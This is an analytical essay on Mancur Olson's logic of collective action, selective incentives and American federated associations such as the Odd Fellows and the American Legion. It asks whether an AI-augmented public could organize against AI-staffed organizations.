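# Selective incentives and federated associations: can an AI-augmented population organize against AI-staffed rivals?

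## Why large groups struggle to organize, and Olson's two remedies

A collective action problem arises when every member of a group would gain from some result, but each gains more by leaving the work to others. If tenants win a rent law, for example, a tenant who stayed at home benefits as much as one who spent her evenings knocking on doors. Economists call such a result a collective good, because everyone in the group enjoys it whether or not they helped to get it, and they call the tenant who stayed at home a free rider. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) used this problem to explain why some groups organize and others do not. He argued that large groups act together only if each member has a personal reason to contribute, either a private benefit or penalty or the opinion of neighbours in a small local unit of a larger federation.

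The old problem of organizing large groups also arises with AI tools. If AI assistants spread widely enough, millions of ordinary people could analyse a budget, draft a legal brief or plan a campaign, work that once took a professional. They would form an augmented population, in which each person is more capable than before but there is no common chain of command. In an AI-staffed organization, by contrast, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) do most of the work under one direction.

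Suppose a legislature is considering a rule that is worth $50 to each of a million people, while blocking it is worth $20 million to an AI-staffed organization. Together, the people have $50 million at stake, far more than the organization. But the organization's director can quickly decide to spend $5 million on the fight, because the organization would receive the whole $20 million benefit. Each person stands to gain only $50, and what she does will have almost no effect on whether she gets it. The organization may well have trouble controlling its agents, but it doesn't have to persuade a million people to contribute.

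### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

Olson began with firms in a competitive industry. They would all like a higher price, yet each increases its output as long as another unit sells for more than it costs to make, so the price falls and they all earn less. A firm that held back on its own would lose even more, because the price would fall anyway and it would have less to sell. Olson applied the same reasoning to lobbying. If the firms want the government to support their price, they need a lobby, which takes money and time, and each firm does best when the others supply both. He then applied the idea to what looks like its hardest case, the nation-state, which can call on patriotism, a common culture and the benefits of law and order. Olson observed that no major state in modern history has managed to support itself through voluntary dues.

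Small groups escape the problem, at least partly, so Olson distinguished three kinds of group. A privileged group has at least one member who gains so much from the collective good that he would pay for all of it himself rather than go without. In an intermediate group, nobody gains that much, but there are few enough members to notice when one stops paying. Everyone can foresee that the others may then stop too, so theory alone can't settle whether the group will get its good. A latent group is so large that no one notices whether any one member contributes. Olson called it latent because it has the capacity to act, but no member has a reason to start.

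A group is privileged if at least one member's share of the total gain is larger than the cost of the good divided by that total gain, because she will then pay for it alone. If a good costs $10 million and is worth $50 million to the group, the threshold is a fifth. If four people share the gain equally, each receives a quarter of it, and any one of them would pay the full bill if she had to. Six equal members fall short, at about 17 percent each, and a million equal members get a millionth each. If AI then cuts the cost to $3 million, the threshold drops to 6 percent. A group of up to sixteen equal members is now privileged, while the group of a million is still latent. On this arithmetic, cheaper collective goods do the most for groups that were already small, such as a handful of large firms.

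Latent groups can have wealth and power. Olson pointed to the shareholders of a large corporation, who have the legal power to dismiss bad managers and a common interest in doing so. They rarely do it, because a shareholder who led the effort would do most of the work and receive only a small share of the gain. The corporation can still act as a unit toward outsiders, since its managers don't have to wait for the shareholders to organize. The same would presumably be true of an AI-staffed firm with a million small investors.

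Olson gave three cumulative reasons why large groups fail to organize. As a group grows, each member's share of the gain shrinks, so the reward for helping becomes less adequate. It also becomes less likely that any small subset of members gains enough to bear the cost for the rest. Finally, organization costs rise. These are the costs of finding, informing, recruiting and administering members, and of bargaining over who pays what, and they are separate from the cost of the collective good itself. Olson noted that total organization costs rise with the number of members, though the cost per head may fall, and that someone must cover a minimum organization cost before the group gets any of the good.

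AI most directly affects the costs of organizing. Software can already write and translate leaflets, answer prospective members' questions at any hour, follow up on missed payments and schedule branch meetings. If all of this became free, some groups that had narrowly failed to organize would succeed, but in a group of a million, each member's share of the gain would still be a millionth.

Olson allowed one exception, in a long footnote. If a good is so cheap that a single person would buy it for herself at full price, a group of millions can have it too. He thought the case trivial in practice. AI makes it a little less trivial, because one capable person with good tools could write a free guide to tenants' rights, or a program that checks payslips for underpayment, and a million others could use it. But in the example above, the cost would have to fall from $10 million to below $50 before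 one member would pay all of it. The cost of winning a law also depends on what the other side spends, and the tools have become cheaper for both sides. Olson added that even where the exception applies, the group gets far too little of the good, because the provider has no reason to provide more as the number of beneficiaries grows.

### Agreement is not enough

Olson concluded that large groups struggle to organize even when their members agree perfectly on the goal and the best way to reach it. He distinguished obstacles that come from a lack of consensus from those that come from a lack of individual incentives, and real groups face both. Some hopes for AI in politics rest on tools that could help a scattered population agree on what it wants, by summarizing what thousands of people think and finding wording that most of them can accept. That agreement would be useful, but the population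 would still face the free-rider problem.

A friendly critic suggested to Olson that a large organization could poll its members, on the understanding that it would drop the collective good unless nearly everyone pledged to pay. Software makes such a poll cheap to run, and can hold each pledge and charge nobody until the total is high enough. Olson thought the suggestion mistaken. If the rule tolerates a few refusals, each member reasons that her own refusal will not defeat the plan, and refuses. If the rule requires every member to pledge, each can hold out for a bribe. His reasoning holds for people who care only about their own payoff. The experiments discussed below bear on how many people are like that.

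### Rewards and penalties that reach one person at a time

Olson argued that selective incentives move members of a latent group to contribute. These are rewards that go only to those who contribute, or penalties that fall only on those who don't. A reward must be worth more to the member than her share of the cost, and a penalty must be worse for her than paying that share. A tote bag offered for a $10 subscription is a large enough reward only if the subscriber thinks the bag is worth more than $10.

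Olson studied the large American trade unions most closely, and he credited their survival above all to a penalty, compulsory membership, under which contracts or customs shut non-members out of the job. Compulsion can't explain how a union starts, though, because a union must exist before it can enforce the rule. Olson argued that unions began as small groups. The first were local and appeared in small workplaces such as print shops and building sites, and viable national unions took more than half a century to follow.

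Rewards mattered in fewer unions, but the railroad brotherhoods (the unions of engineers, conductors and other train crew) are one example. In the early days of American railroads, accidents were common and many insurance companies would not sell to railroad workers. The brotherhoods did, and the conductors' union for a time promoted little else. The American Medical Association, the doctors' professional body, and its local societies helped members to fight malpractice suits. They also published journals that doctors wanted; one Michigan survey that Olson cited found that 89 percent of doctors received the Association's own journal. In each case members could not easily get the same thing elsewhere. By the 1960s, though, a doctor outside the local society could usually buy malpractice insurance, apparently at a higher price, so the societies' hold on doctors was much weaker than the brotherhoods'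 hold on workers who could get no other insurance.

Paying for a collective good in this way, out of the proceeds of a private service sold to members, is called by-product financing. Somebody must first think of the service, and Olson discussed this organizer, whom he called an entrepreneur, in a 1971 appendix. Large groups have much to gain from organizing, so many people usually want to lead them. The ones who succeed are, in his words, innovators "with selective incentives". AI tools probably help an individual most in this role. A person with an idea for a members' service can now build and test it without first raising money for a staff, though it must still be a service that people will pay extra for.

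### Social standing and the federal group

Social standing is also a selective incentive. Friends can shun someone who never takes a turn, and a club can expel him, while those who contribute keep the group's respect. Olson held that such motives strengthen his argument, because respect goes to individuals rather than to the whole group. But he thought they operate mainly where people meet face to face. He gave the example of farmers, each of whom helps push down the price for all the others by raising output. The most productive farmer in a district still usually has the highest status there, because his neighbours judge him by their own standards and not by the interest that growers nationwide share in a higher price.

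Social pressure can reach a group of millions in one way, which Olson called the federal group. A federal group is divided into many small ones, each with a reason to join the others in a body that represents them all. The central body provides a service that the local units want. In return, the local units press their members to pay for the goals of the whole, using praise, embarrassment and the prospect of meeting the same people next month. The incentive passes from the centre to the branch and then from the branch to the person, and social pressure works only in the second step. Olson gave the idea little more than a paragraph in his chapter on group size. From here on, "federation" means an association of local units that elect or send representatives to regional and national bodies.

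AI could plausibly strengthen the link between centre and branch. A branch with forty members and no paid officer would have a good reason to stay affiliated if the centre supplied bookkeeping, legal answers, training material and help with negotiations, all of which AI makes cheaper to provide. The link between a branch and its members depends on people knowing one another, and they might meet less often once software saves them time.

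### Can records make a contribution noticeable?

Olson conceded in a footnote that better records could partly remedy latency, in which nobody notices whether a given member contributes. A group can publish who has contributed and who has not, so that the common effort does not collapse merely because members lack information. He therefore defined noticeability by a group's actual knowledge and arrangements, not by its size alone. The economist Jerome Rothenberg, who commented on the manuscript, thought groups could go much further and create what the footnote calls "artificial noticeability". Olson doubted this and knew of no practical example of a group that had done much along these lines beyond improving information.

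Olson was writing in the 1960s, when tracking what each of a million people had done would have taken a building full of clerks. AI could log every payment, shift, phone call and letter for pennies, but that would give him only partial reason to change his mind. Records let members see who has stopped contributing, whereas Olson's test for a latent group is whether one member's conduct perceptibly affects anyone else's burden or benefit. If a million people each pay $10 towards a collective good and one stops, the others each owe an extra thousandth of a cent. The record shows her lapse but doesn't make it matter more to them. She faces a consequence only if someone reacts, for example if the association withdraws her discount or the branch secretary calls her. That reaction is a selective incentive. Good records make such incentives cheaper to target but don't replace them.

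Some evidence supports Rothenberg. Elinor Ostrom's *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* (2000) describes an experiment in which players first divided a sum of money with a partner who had no say. They then played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. Before this second game, the experimenter told each player whether the opponent had been generous or stingy in the first. Generous players cooperated 69 percent of the time with opponents they knew to be generous, and 39 percent of the time with stingy ones. Ostrom also drew on models of how cooperative habits spread, in which only the selfish survive in a large population if there is no information about who is trustworthy. If there is a signal that is merely better than chance, the trustworthy persist in substantial numbers, so imperfect records might be good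 enough. However, the experiment involved pairs, who feel the consequences of one another's choices directly, and members of a latent group do not. A hostile employer could also use a record of who gave time to a union to identify its supporters.

### What a levy does to the price of membership

An example with invented figures shows which savings from AI help an association and which do not. As before, a million people would each gain $50 from a collective good that costs $10 million, and any smaller sum buys a proportionate part of it. A volunteer who gives $10 buys a millionth of the good. That millionth is worth $50 in total, but the $50 is spread over a million people, so she gets back only $0.00005.

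An association could instead sell her a private benefit, such as legal advice or insurance, for $40 a year. The benefit costs $30 to supply, and the other $10 is the levy, the part of her dues that pays for the collective good. If all million join, the levies cover the $10 million. But a commercial rival can sell the same benefit without the levy for $31, including a dollar of profit. A member who switches saves $9 and keeps her $50 gain from the collective good, as long as enough others stay.

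The table follows that $9 gap through some changes.

| Case | Cost of supplying the benefit | Levy | Association's price | Rival's price | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $30 | $10 | $40 | $31 | $9 |
| AI cuts the supply cost for both sellers | $5 | $10 | $15 | $6 | $9 |
| AI also cuts the collective good to $3 million | $5 | $3 | $8 | $6 | $2 |
| Starting point, but only half the members stay | $30 | $20 | $50 | $31 | $19 |

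Both sellers bear the supply cost, so the gap between their prices is the levy per member minus the rival's profit margin. AI that makes the service cheaper for everyone leaves that gap unchanged but makes it larger relative to the rival's price. The association's price starts 29 percent above the rival's and is two and a half times the rival's once the service costs $5. The gap would shrink if the collective good became cheaper, or if the association saved on organization costs that the rival does not bear, such as holding elections and running branches. Sharper competition widens the gap: if AI lets the rival operate on a margin of ten cents, the gap in the first row grows to $9.90.

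The last row shows how such an association can collapse. When half the members leave, the levy on those who stay doubles, which gives them more reason to leave too.

Olson acknowledged that an organization selling in a perfectly competitive market, with no special advantage, has no surplus to spend on a lobby. He answered that most markets are not perfectly competitive, and that an association's political work may bring it tax favours or a good reputation that helps its sales. The economist George Stigler later turned the same problem into a general criticism of by-product financing. Whichever of Olson's answers applies, the member must get something worth more than $9 that the rival can't copy. Otherwise, she has to pay the $9 knowingly, because she wants the collective good and thinks it fair to pay for it.

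### Do people contribute more than Olson predicted?

Olson did not think such goodwill would be enough to organize a large group. He argued that even a wholly unselfish member would not contribute, because no one would notice the result, and he compared the attempt to fighting a flood with a pail. This is one of the book's weaker arguments. In the example, a $10 gift produces $50 of benefit for other people, five times what a neighbour would gain from receiving the $10 in cash. An altruist who adds up small gains therefore has good reason to give, even though no single recipient could notice the difference.

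People do contribute to public goods. They vote, join voluntary associations and pay taxes they could probably dodge. Ostrom compared the prediction of zero contributions with a very large body of public goods experiments. In the usual design, each player receives a stake and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. Ten units from one player might bring five units to every member of the group, so a group of ten gets fifty back but the giver loses five. A purely selfish player therefore gives nothing. The players in these experiments put in between 40 and 60 percent of their stakes in the first round. Contributions fell over later rounds, and more than 70 percent of players gave nothing in a round they knew was the last.

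Ostrom explained the pattern by a mix of types of people. Some are selfish. Others are conditional cooperators, who start by contributing and continue while enough others do, or willing punishers, who will spend their own money to penalize free riders. When the least patient conditional cooperators see free riding, they cut back, which discourages the next least patient, and without some check contributions keep falling. Two kinds of check worked well. Players who could talk face to face contributed substantially more, right to the final round, even though their promises were not binding. The same promises sent by computer had much less effect. Where the rules let players punish low contributors, they paid to do so.

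In *The Logic of Reciprocity* (2003), the Yale law professor Dan Kahan wrote more bluntly that "Olson's Logic is false". He thought most people want to do their fair share but hate being taken for suckers, so whether they contribute depends on how many others do. If they respond slightly more than proportionately to others' contributions, a group in which 60 percent contribute will move towards full cooperation, and one in which 40 percent contribute will move towards none. Kahan also argued that conspicuous incentives can do harm, because a reward or a fine may lead people to think that others would not cooperate unprompted. In a Swiss study he cited, just over half the respondents would accept a nuclear waste site in their community, but fewer than a quarter would after an offer of money. In Minnesota, taxpayers who received a letter saying that cheating was rarer than most people supposed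 reported more income and claimed fewer deductions than a comparison group. They also paid more than people who received a letter threatening closer audits.

This is strong evidence against the claim that members of large groups give nothing, but weaker evidence that a large group can do without selective incentives. The player in the laboratory who gives ten units gets five back at once. The volunteer in the levy example gets back five millionths of a dollar per dollar, a return 100,000 times smaller, and she will never meet most of the people whose conduct is supposed to reassure her. The Minnesota taxpayers did form a large group, but they were deciding how honestly to pay a compulsory tax, with penalties in the background. Kahan himself still saw a role for penalties, because some people free ride whatever anyone else does, and if they go unpunished the less patient cooperators stop cooperating,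 and then the others do too. Ostrom found the same in the field, where shared fisheries and irrigation systems that had lasted for generations had clear membership rules, monitors answerable to the users, and sanctions that began mildly and grew. Ostrom (2009) still wrote that "the problem of collective action remains".

The objection changes how much a selective incentive has to accomplish and how an association should present it. Kahan argued that a credible reward or penalty can raise trust among members who expect most others to shirk, but can look like an insult to those who expect goodwill. If an association uses AI records to tell each member that 80 percent of her branch has paid, the message works like the Minnesota letter, provided it is true. Broadcasting the names of defaulters may instead teach everyone that defaulting is normal. Conditional pledges also look better than Olson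 allowed, because a threshold protects conditional cooperators from being the only ones to pay, even if it does nothing to sway hardened free riders.

Goodwill can also cover part of a price gap, so the size of the gap matters. Suppose half of the million members would knowingly pay up to $6 a year more than the rival charges, as long as the others in that half do too. At the starting point, those 500,000 members must cover the whole $10 million, or $20 each. That is $19 more than the rival charges, so the association fails. If AI has cut the cost of the collective good to $3 million, they pay $6 each, which is $5 more than the rival charges, and the association survives without the other 500,000.

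## American mass-membership federations from the 1820s to the 1950s

Americans had been building federations of the kind Olson described for more than a century before he wrote. The political scientist Theda Skocpol found in *Voice and Inequality* that in 1955 more than two dozen of them each enrolled between 1 and 12 percent of American adults. They included fraternal orders, women's clubs, veterans' associations and church groups, and few could force people to join. They relied on dues, letters and meetings in rented halls.

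### How organizers built them

Hundreds of other associations copied the model of the Independent Order of Odd Fellows. The first Odd Fellows were English working men who met for moral rituals and helped one another in sickness, and immigrants brought the custom to American ports. Skocpol, Ganz and Munson (2000), in *A Nation of Organizers*, describe how the Baltimore members built a national body. During the 1820s they divided their order into a local lodge, a Grand Lodge for Maryland and a Grand Lodge of the United States. They then invited lodges elsewhere to form their own state bodies, independent of Maryland's, and send representatives to the national meetings. The order's founder, Thomas Wildey, travelled constantly, starting new lodges.

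Temperance campaigners tried several ways of organizing. The American Temperance Society ran everything from the top, lost its popular following and became a centre for publishing and lobbying. The Washingtonians of the 1840s had flexible local groups with few rules and no state or national bodies, and they faded once the first enthusiasm had passed. The Sons of Temperance (1842) and the Good Templars (1851) lasted longer. Both combined the cause with lodge ritual and elected representatives at every level.

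During the Civil War, a generation of Americans learned to raise local volunteers and combine them into state and national bodies, and many of the largest federations formed after it. Union veterans formed the Grand Army of the Republic. The president sent Oliver Kelley, an agriculture official, to survey the defeated South, where his contacts among the Freemasons helped him get a hearing. In 1867 he and some fellow officials founded the Grange, a fraternity for farmers. Women who had protested outside saloons in the Midwest founded the Woman's Christian Temperance Union (WCTU) in Cleveland in 1874, after a committee with one woman from each state called for the meeting. After the First World War, army officers organized the American Legion from the top down, as Skocpol notes in an essay for The American Prospect, and the Veterans Administration later helped it.

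These founders copied the shape of American government partly because it was familiar and respectable, and partly because their opponents were already organized. In 1881 the head of the Good Templars explained that the drink trade had strong local, state and national organizations, so his order needed a body to match each one, with the state lodge opposing the state liquor union and the national lodge opposing the brewers' and distillers' national associations.

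### How many groups took the federal form

Skocpol and colleagues tested the common belief that American voluntary groups had been small, local and spontaneous. They searched directories and histories for every group, apart from churches and political parties, that had ever enrolled at least 1 percent of American adults, or of men or women if the group admitted only one sex. They found 58 and traced the origins and government of the 46 that had reached that size before the 1940s.

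Thirty-four of the associations had local, state and national tiers with elected representatives. Six joined local units directly to a national centre, four had some other layered arrangement, and two never formed a national centre. In 61 percent of cases the founders aimed to organize the whole country from the start, and only 13 percent of the associations arose by joining existing groups together.

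A list of the largest associations would naturally include many federations, so Skocpol and colleagues also classified every group they found in the directories of 26 cities, most of them for 1910. On average, 78 percent of the groups belonged to a regional or national federation, with a range from 63 percent in Boston to 94.5 percent in Rome, Georgia. They counted churches and unions as federated, so the share of groups that worked like the Odd Fellows was much lower.

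### The machinery, from the organizer to the delegate

An order often spread through members who moved. David Royal, who built railway cars, had joined the Knights of Pythias in Delaware before he arrived in Minneapolis in 1869. Over the next winter he promoted the order at work and collected 13 names. He wrote to its national head, Samuel Read, who sent him application forms and instructions. Read later told him that another member, Jacob Heisser, had just moved to the city and also wanted to start a lodge. The two men worked together, and in July 1870 Read came to Minneapolis to set up the lodge.

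Once a state had enough chapters, usually five to twelve, they could apply to the national body for a state charter. National leaders often built this middle tier before or while they gained a mass membership. Of 30 three-tier federations that Skocpol and colleagues could date, 11 had units in at least 60 percent of the states before they had enrolled 1 percent of adults, and about half reached both marks at around the same time. Skocpol and colleagues argue that recruiting took hundreds or thousands of middle-rank leaders, who needed public credit for their work and a share of local dues to pay for it.

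The *Constitution and By-Laws* of Lincoln Lodge No. 49, I.O.O.F. (1907), an Odd Fellows lodge in Benwood, West Virginia, required each member to pay $1.30 a quarter, plus 10 cents towards nurses for the sick, and a dollar more whenever a member died. The lodge paid the state's Grand Lodge a capitation tax, a sum per member that the Grand Lodge set from time to time. The tax covered the upper tier's running costs and any levy for collective goods.

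Every six months, each lodge had to send the Grand Lodge a report and the tax. The Grand Secretary withheld the new password until both arrived, and a lodge that sent nothing for a year forfeited its charter, books and funds. Likewise, a member who fell 13 weeks behind on dues lost his vote, his right to hold office and the password, and after a year the lodge dropped him. The order used the password as a selective incentive first on lodges and then on their members, the two-step link that Olson later described.

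Lodges elected the people who governed the upper tiers. Under the *Constitution* of Templar Lodge No. 17, I.O.O.F., in San Francisco, a lodge sent one representative to the state's Grand Lodge for its first fifty members and another for every further fifty. In West Virginia the representative had to be a Past Grand, a man who had served as Noble Grand, the lodge's presiding officer. To become Noble Grand, he had to have served a term as Vice Grand, and before that in some lesser post. Terms lasted six months, and a man who left an office could not run for it again against a qualified newcomer for a year.

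The roll printed with Lincoln Lodge's by-laws names about 65 full members, and 34 of them were Past Grands. Through this rotation, about half of the full members had spent six months in charge of a weekly meeting.

A local member could rise to national office. Harry Colmery, a lawyer and First World War veteran, moved to Topeka, Kansas, in 1919 and took on posts in his local branch of the American Legion, then in its state department and then nationally (American Legion, 2015). He chaired the Legion's legislative committee and later served as national commander.

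### What members got for their dues

After the first week of an illness, a full member of Lincoln Lodge received $5 a week for 13 weeks, then $2.50 a week for 39 weeks, and $1 a week after that. His family received $100 for his funeral. One week of full sick pay nearly equalled a year's ordinary dues of $5.20. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Fraternal Lodges Supply Health Benefits* ranks fraternal orders as the most important source of sickness cover in the United States during the century before the Second World War. The Social Welfare History Project's *Reciprocal Aid* stresses that members could take the money without shame, since they had paid in and nobody regarded it as charity.

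These payments were selective incentives because the lodge stopped them when a member fell three months behind on his dues. Only members could take part in the ritual, earn degrees (the ranks through which a man advanced) or hold office. A member who travelled could carry a visiting card, valid for up to a year, that got him into lodges elsewhere, and if he fell sick far from home he could ask the nearest lodge for care. A purely local club could not offer this. The seven men who petitioned for an Odd Fellows lodge in St. Louis came from England and three American states, and all but one had moved on before it opened in 1834, but the lodge had 115 members a year later.

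Friendship is harder to classify, because a man who stopped paying would presumably keep his friends but lose the weekly evening with them. The lodge also fined any member who missed a brother's funeral after due notice a dollar, about ten weeks' dues. The larger federations' political gains, such as temperance laws or veterans' pensions, were not selective, because outsiders benefited too.

Commercial insurers can offer the same sick pay as fraternal orders. Hundreds of fraternal orders that sold insurance rose and fell between 1880 and 1920, and most stayed small. Many became insolvent, and after 1910 the more successful ones tended to merge or become ordinary insurance companies.

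Lodge members knew one another, which gave the lodge an advantage over an insurer. Two members had to recommend an applicant, three more investigated his character and habits, and three black balls in a secret ballot were enough to reject him. Officers visited anyone who claimed sick pay, which was a kindness and must also have made it awkward to fake an illness.

Both rulebooks limited membership to white men, and Skocpol writes that virtually all the fellowship federations of the 1950s had racial exclusion built into their rules or practices, openly or not. The Good Templars, who admitted women and African Americans and let them serve as elected leaders, were an early exception. The evidence doesn't show how much of the trust inside a typical lodge depended on excluding others, which an association that wants to copy the lodge would need to know.

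### National design or local ties?

The political scientists Gerald Gamm and Robert Putnam, who had used the directories of the same 26 cities, reached a very different view. They found more groups per head in smaller cities and outside the East, and concluded that associations form most easily in small, slow-growing communities of similar people. In his earlier work on Italy, Putnam had left out the local branches of national organizations because, he argued, groups started by outsiders often fail. If that is right, a lodge in Benwood was strong because its members were already neighbours, and they would have found another reason to meet without an organizer.

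Skocpol and colleagues tested survival by following named groups in eight small cities through four directories between about 1890 and 1920. They counted a group as stable if it appeared in three directories in a row or in the last two. On average, 60 percent of the chapters of the largest federations were stable, compared with 19 percent of the purely local groups. Churches had the highest rate, at 79 percent, while only 24 percent of unions were stable. Skocpol and colleagues credit the chapters' survival to help from state and national officers, who forgave part of a chapter's dues in hard times, asked neighbouring chapters to support a weak one and raised money when a hall burned down.

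This comparison favors the largest federations, because a federation whose chapters kept folding would never have enrolled 1 percent of adults, so the category is partly selected for survival. Chapters of smaller federations are a fairer test, and only 30 percent of them lasted. That is still more than the 19 percent of purely local groups, but in two of the eight cities the local groups lasted better. Affiliation on its own probably gave chapters a modest advantage.

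A federation could also have a national framework for decades before it had many members. The WCTU had organizations in 60 percent of states and territories by the early 1880s but did not enrol 1 percent of American women until the late 1910s. Yet federations may have prompted local organizing. An 1898 history of women's clubs, written by an enthusiast, estimated that more than two-thirds of the clubs in Nebraska's state federation would never have formed without it, and described a town of 1,500 people that had gone ten years without a literary society before the federation arrived.

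Skocpol and colleagues describe the federations as a mixture of direction from above and effort from below, in which members had to attend, pay and elect decent officers. That seems right, since national design explains why so many towns had a lodge and why it survived a bad year, but local ties better explain why a particular man paid his $1.30 and came on Saturday night.

### The American Legion and the GI Bill

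By Skocpol's count, between half and two-thirds of the 20 largest membership associations of the 1950s had taken part in legislative campaigns or public crusades. The GI Bill of 1944 was probably the largest result any of them could claim. It offered World War II veterans paid education and training, help with home and business loans, and unemployment payments for up to a year. Mettler (2009), in *The Creation of the G.I. Bill of Rights of 1944*, reports that 51 percent of veterans used the education and training provisions and 2.2 million of them studied for a college or graduate degree.

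A veteran received these benefits whether or not he had ever paid dues to the Legion. In 1943 most Legion members were still First World War veterans, who stood to gain little from the main provisions. Their leaders may have hoped to recruit the younger men, but private benefits alone do not easily explain a campaign on behalf of other people.

The American Legion's staff began by collecting cases of disabled men who had lived on charity while waiting months for government help, according to its magazine (American Legion, 1969). By its own account, the Legion compiled more than 1,500 such cases for Congress in 24 hours. Colmery drafted the GI Bill in longhand in a Washington hotel room in December 1943. The Senate passed it unanimously in March 1944, but the House stalled over the unemployment payments. The American Legion's *The GI Bill* credits a nationwide petition drive and the editorials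 of the Hearst newspapers with helping to move the House, which passed the bill in May. The House members of the committee merging the two versions then split three to three, until Representative John Gibson flew in overnight to break the tie.

Congress would very likely have passed some law for veterans without the Legion. Washington already had its own reasons to act. Batten (2025), in *The G.I. Bill Higher Education and American Society*, describes official fears of unrest among millions of idle veterans, and contemporary estimates that the war had cost the country 1.4 million student-years of undergraduate training. The government also wanted to control the flow of veterans into the labour market, according to the National WWII Museum's *Preparing for the Citizen Soldier's Return*. The rival Veterans of Foreign Wars (VFW) points out that it had called for free college or trade education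 in 1943 and found a senator to sponsor a bill.

Without the American Legion, the GI Bill of 1944 would probably have been smaller. President Roosevelt first proposed a much more limited programme, according to the *Servicemen's Readjustment Act of 1944* article on Kris Yotam's wiki, and VFW leaders feared that the Legion's broad education benefits would use up money needed for other kinds of compensation. Skocpol argues in The American Prospect that without the Legion, college would not have opened so fully to working-class and middle-class Americans. Roosevelt's first proposal and the VFW's fears support her argument.

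The federation as a whole, as distinct from its few able leaders, deserves only part of that credit. One lawyer wrote the draft, and a newspaper chain supplied much of the publicity. *Forging a Veteran-State Social Contract*, a history of the Legion up to 1956, also lists the chairmen of the congressional committees and the head of the Veterans Administration as key players. The posts were best placed to supply signatures and pressure from members' home districts. But the petition and the editorials ran during the same weeks, so it is impossible to tell how many votes each changed.

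A later fight is a better test because this time official opinion was against the Legion. In 1947 Congress created the First Hoover Commission to make the executive branch more efficient, and the commission proposed reforms to veterans' affairs. The historian Olivier Burtin shows that the Legion's counter-campaign defeated all of them. He too finds that the Legion had allies inside the government, but he stresses that local activists took part as well as national leaders. Stopping a reform is usually easier than passing a law, so the case is better evidence that the federation could defend a benefit than that it could win one.

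### Which of a lodge's tasks could AI do?

The rulebooks list a lodge's work in such detail that one can go through it job by job.

| Task | Who did it | What AI could take over | What doing it gave the members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes, letters, notices | Recording secretary | Nearly all | Little |
| Dues accounts, returns to the Grand Lodge | Permanent secretary, treasurer | Nearly all, with a person answerable for the money | Little, as long as the books were honest |
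| Programmes, balls to attract members | Committees | Planning and publicity | Some shared effort |
| Vetting applicants | Three members | Checks of records | A newcomer whom someone had vouched for |
| Presiding | Noble Grand | Prompts on procedure | Rank, and practice in running things |
| Visiting the sick, attending funerals | Officers, then every member in turn | The rota | Evidence that others would do the same for them |

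Odd Fellows lodges kept extensive records, but the clerical work cost little. The inventory of the Filson Historical Society's *Independent Order of Odd Fellows Records, 1844-1953* lists many volumes of minutes, accounts, statistics, and registers of officers and visitors. Lincoln Lodge paid its secretary $40 a year and its janitor $89. If its roughly 65 members all paid their regular dues, the secretary's pay took about 12 percent of the lodge's income, or about 60 cents a member. Templar Lodge paid its permanent secretary $300, so a city lodge had more to save. Even there, AI would have cut a modest cost without reducing spending on rent, lamps or sick pay.

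The Odd Fellows seem to have regarded bookkeeping as separate from the work that prepared members for higher office. In San Francisco, a man had to serve 26 weeks in a lesser office before he could become Vice Grand, and service as permanent secretary did not count. So little would have been lost if a machine had kept the accounts. But if software had run the meetings well, members might have let the same capable person chair them every year. The meetings might have gone more smoothly, but fewer members would ever have been in charge of anything, and the lodge would have had fewer people fit to represent it at higher levels of the order.

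Visiting the sick shows the problem most clearly. In West Virginia the Noble Grand or Vice Grand had to call on a sick member within 24 hours, and then at least once a week. If the patient needed someone overnight, the secretary summoned a different group of members each night, working up from the bottom of the membership list, and read out the names of any who failed to come at the next meeting. The rule also let a lodge hire a nurse instead, and Lincoln Lodge was already collecting 10 cents a quarter for one. A nurse no doubt gave better care, but hiring one did not show that members could be relied on, as losing a night's sleep for a lodge brother did.

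An AI assistant that telephoned every sick member twice a day would be cheaper still, and some patients would be glad of it, but its calls would not show them whether their fellow members cared. In Ostrom's experiments, promises had more effect when people made them face to face, and an evening at a bedside takes more effort than a promise, so it is stronger evidence that the visitor cares. AI could help by doing an officer's accounts so that he had time for more visits. Whether he used the time that way would depend on other members noticing. At Lincoln Lodge, a member who ignored a summons to the sickbed without a satisfactory excuse faced a fine.

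## Staff-run advocacy groups and online campaigns that needed fewer members

The large federations began to shrink within two decades of the GI Bill. In his 1995 essay *Bowling Alone*, Putnam reported that the Masons had lost 39 percent of their members since 1959, and the General Federation of Women's Clubs 59 percent since 1964. The PTA, the national association of parents and teachers, fell from more than 12 million members in 1964 to about 5 million in 1982, though it later recovered some of them. Yet Americans were founding national associations faster than ever. Skocpol gives totals of about 6,000 in 1960 and 23,000 in 1990. Business groups fell from 42 to 17.5 percent of the total, while social welfare and public affairs groups rose from 6 to 17 percent.

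Skocpol (2003), in *Diminished Democracy*, called the shift to staff-run advocacy groups a move from membership to management, because professionals ran most of the new groups. These groups could reach supporters cheaply by computerized mail, so their history is a partial test of what happens to members when an association's work gets cheaper.

### From chapters to mailing lists

In the nineteenth century Frances Willard built up the WCTU by travelling the country and recruiting organizers to start chapters. John Gardner used a different method in the early 1970s to start Common Cause, a lobby for government reform. According to The American Prospect's *Associations Without Members*, he raised the first money from several wealthy friends, contacted national reporters and bought mailing lists to ask large numbers of people for modest donations. Marian Wright Edelman, a civil rights lawyer,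 needed even fewer supporters. She came to Washington in the late 1960s to defend a preschool programme in Mississippi and decided that speaking for children was a good way to win sympathy for the poor. She then obtained foundation grants for the Children's Defense Fund and hired researchers and lobbyists.

Some associations kept their chapters, but each chapter came to represent many more people. The table shows the membership figures from the same essay divided by the number of local units.

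| Association | Year | Members | Local units | Members per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Federation of Women's Clubs | 1955 | 826,000 | 15,168 | 54 |
| National Audubon Society | 1958 | 30,000 | 330 | 91 |
| National Audubon Society | 1990s | 600,000 | just over 500 | nearly 1,200 |
| Sierra Club | 1990 | 565,000 | 378 | about 1,500 |
| National Organization for Women | 1978 | 125,000 | 700 | 179 |
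| National Organization for Women | 1993 | 280,000 | 800 | 350 |

A club of 54 women could meet in one room, but most of the 1,500 people attached to a typical Sierra Club group can't have come to its meetings, so for them membership must have meant a subscription.

Skocpol argued in The American Prospect that foundation grants and computerized mailings raised money more easily than small dues collected repeatedly from millions of people, and that the new advocacy groups valued paid experts above volunteer leaders. Their heads therefore had little reason to recruit on a large scale or to share control with chapters. Kenneth Godwin and Robert Cameron Mitchell, whom she quotes, noted that supporters who join by mail "contribute without 'meddling'".

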